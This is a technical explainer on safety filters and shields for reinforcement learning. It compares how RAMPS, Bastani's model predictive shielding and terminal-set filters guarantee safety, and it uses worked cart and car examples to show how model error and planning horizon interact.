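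*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) presents a method for anticipating changes such as heavier traffic. The method forecasts conditions for the next ten or more episodes and recalibrates its uncertainty on a sliding window of recent episodes. Collisions fell substantially in simulated driving. However, the calibration score measures only the forecast for the next episode, but the method applies the same threshold to forecasts for later episodes.

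### When no plan passes the check

A correct error bound is of little use if the filter finds no plan. Theorem 1 of Ambadkar and colleagues assumes that the filter always finds one. If the quadratic program has a solution at every step and no error exceeds ε, the system stays in the safe set forever. The proof is by induction. A plan that passes the check keeps the next state safe for every allowed error, and the same argument applies from that state if a plan exists there too.

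The proof needs a small correction for limits on quantities that an action affects only after a delay. RAMPS checks the pendulum's angle only from two steps ahead onward, so the current check does not cover the next angle. The previous check already covered it, except at the start, when the engineer has to know that the next angle will be safe.

Ambadkar and colleagues acknowledge that feasibility at every step is difficult to prove for a learned model, and note that earlier shielding methods make similar assumptions. As evidence of feasibility, they report that the quadratic program had a solution in over 98% of steps. At that rate, up to 20 steps in an episode of 1,000 could still lack a plan, and these are likely to be the most dangerous steps because fewer plans are available near the limits.

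The backup policy never acted on the pendulum or SafeHumanoid, but RAMPS with PPO still had dozens of violations on the pendulum and more than 100 on SafeHumanoid. If these figures describe the same runs, failure to find a plan cannot explain the violations. Prediction errors larger than ε probably caused them, unless they happened while RAMPS was still collecting data for its first model.

If a filter's plans must end in a terminal set, its safety guarantee does not have to assume that a new plan can be found at every step, because the system can follow the last stored plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter needs to find a plan only at the start, and not even then if the system starts inside the terminal set.

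Updating the error bound during operation can break this argument, since the stored plan may fail under the new bound. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) therefore calibrates the bounds for all starting times and prediction steps together, so one failure probability covers them all. The task has a fixed length and each plan runs to its end, so the horizon shrinks as the task proceeds. *A Risk-Aware Adaptive Robust MPC with Learned Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) claims both adaptation and recursive feasibility for a system with changing parameters. Its test system was a simulated voltage converter, which is much simpler than a walking robot.

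### Acting only if a backup can recover

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) describes a shield that checks each proposed action using a fixed backup policy, such as full braking, and a set of states in which the system can safely stay at rest. Because the backup policy is fixed, the shield does not have to search for a plan.

1. Simulate one step with the agent's action.
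2. From the resulting state, simulate the backup policy for up to $N$ steps.
3. If the system reaches a safe rest state without leaving the safe set on the way, carry out the agent's action.
4. Otherwise, carry out the backup policy's action.

Bastani calls a state recoverable if the backup policy can safely bring the system to rest from there. The system starts at rest, so its first state is recoverable. The shield allows an action only if the next state is recoverable. If it rejects the action, the backup policy continues along a route already known to be safe. Every later state is therefore recoverable, whatever the agent proposes.

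For the car at position 9.85 with a velocity of 0.9, the shield rejects any acceleration above $-3.5$, the same limit as in the three-step check with an exact model. If the agent proposes 0, the filter that picks the closest safe action brakes at $-3.5$, but the shield brakes at $-5$. The shield may also reject safe actions, because it considers only one continuation. A poor backup policy therefore makes the agent slower but not less safe. Bastani suggests using reinforcement learning to train the part of the backup policy that brings the system to rest, since the safety proof does not depend on how good that part is.

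The guarantee requires known dynamics without random disturbances. For unstable rest states, such as a balanced pole, it also requires a feedback controller and a region around the rest state where that controller provably works. Bastani calculates this region for polynomial dynamics. For other systems, he uses local polynomial approximations and accepts that the formal guarantee no longer holds.

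In Li and Bastani's simulations with random disturbances, a shield that ignored the disturbances was only slightly safer than the agent alone. Their robust shield avoided this problem, but on the hardest task it reduced the agent's probability of reaching its goal by about 20%. Ambadkar and colleagues tested a later variant, from *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), on the simulated walking robots, where it had more than 1,000 violations within the first 20,000 to 30,000 steps.

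The table shows what each method does when the proposed action fails and no new plan is available.

| Method | What it does | What it can promise |
|---|---|---|
| RAMPS | Switches to a backup policy | Nothing under Theorem 1, which assumes that a plan exists |
| SPICE | Switches to a simple backup controller | Nothing; the controller is not always safe |
| SPARKD | Allows violations at a high penalty | A low predicted violation, not safety |
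| UPSi, tested version | Follows the stored plan, then lets the agent's action through | Nothing formal |
| Wabersich and Zeilinger | Follows the stored plan with feedback, then the terminal controller | Safety forever if every disturbance is in the known set |
| Bastani | Follows the backup policy to a state of rest | Safety forever if the dynamics are known and free of disturbances |

Both guarantees of lasting safety require knowledge that a learned model does not supply. A car can often come close to meeting this requirement because its brakes work in almost any state and stopping is usually safe, but a walking robot in mid-stride has no comparable action.

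### Choosing the horizon

A filter without a terminal set or a recovery check needs a horizon long enough to detect danger in time. Suppose a cart on a rail has to stay between positions $-1$ and 1. It moves like the car, with accelerations from $-5$ to 5, and the one-step error in position and in velocity is at most 0.01. The cart is at 0.4 and has a velocity of 2. If the agent does not brake now, the cart will be at 0.6 after one step and will need another 0.5 to stop, so it will hit the end of the rail.

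The table gives the accumulated margin and the highest first acceleration that passes a check without the factor λ.

| Horizon | Margin | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 5 (no restriction) |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.05 | $-3.2$ |
| 5 | 0.06 | $-4$ |
| 10 | 0.15 | $-4$ |
| 36 | 0.99 | $-4$ |
| 37 | 1.04 | No plan |

With a horizon of 2 or 3, the filter lets the agent continue at full speed until it can no longer avoid a collision. A horizon of 4 is nearly enough, but if every error is as harmful as possible, a cart that brakes at $-3.2$ and then at full strength still ends up 0.03 past the end of the rail. A horizon of 5 is enough, because the cart needs four steps to stop from a velocity of 2 and the agent's action takes one more. A longer horizon makes no difference until the margin exceeds 1. Beyond that, no planned position is acceptable, even for a cart standing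 still in the middle of the rail.

The cart's speed and braking strength therefore set the shortest useful horizon, and the model's error sets the longest. With an ε of 0.05, no plan exists for horizons of 13 steps or more. With an ε of 0.17, the margin exceeds 1 at five steps, so no horizon works. The engineer would have to improve the model, slow the cart down or add feedback to the prediction.

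With a terminal set, too short a horizon makes the agent slower instead of causing a crash. If every plan has to end with the cart at rest, no three-step plan exists at a velocity of 2, and the filter rejects the agent's action. Bastani's shield also rejects the action when the backup policy cannot bring the system to rest within $N$ steps.
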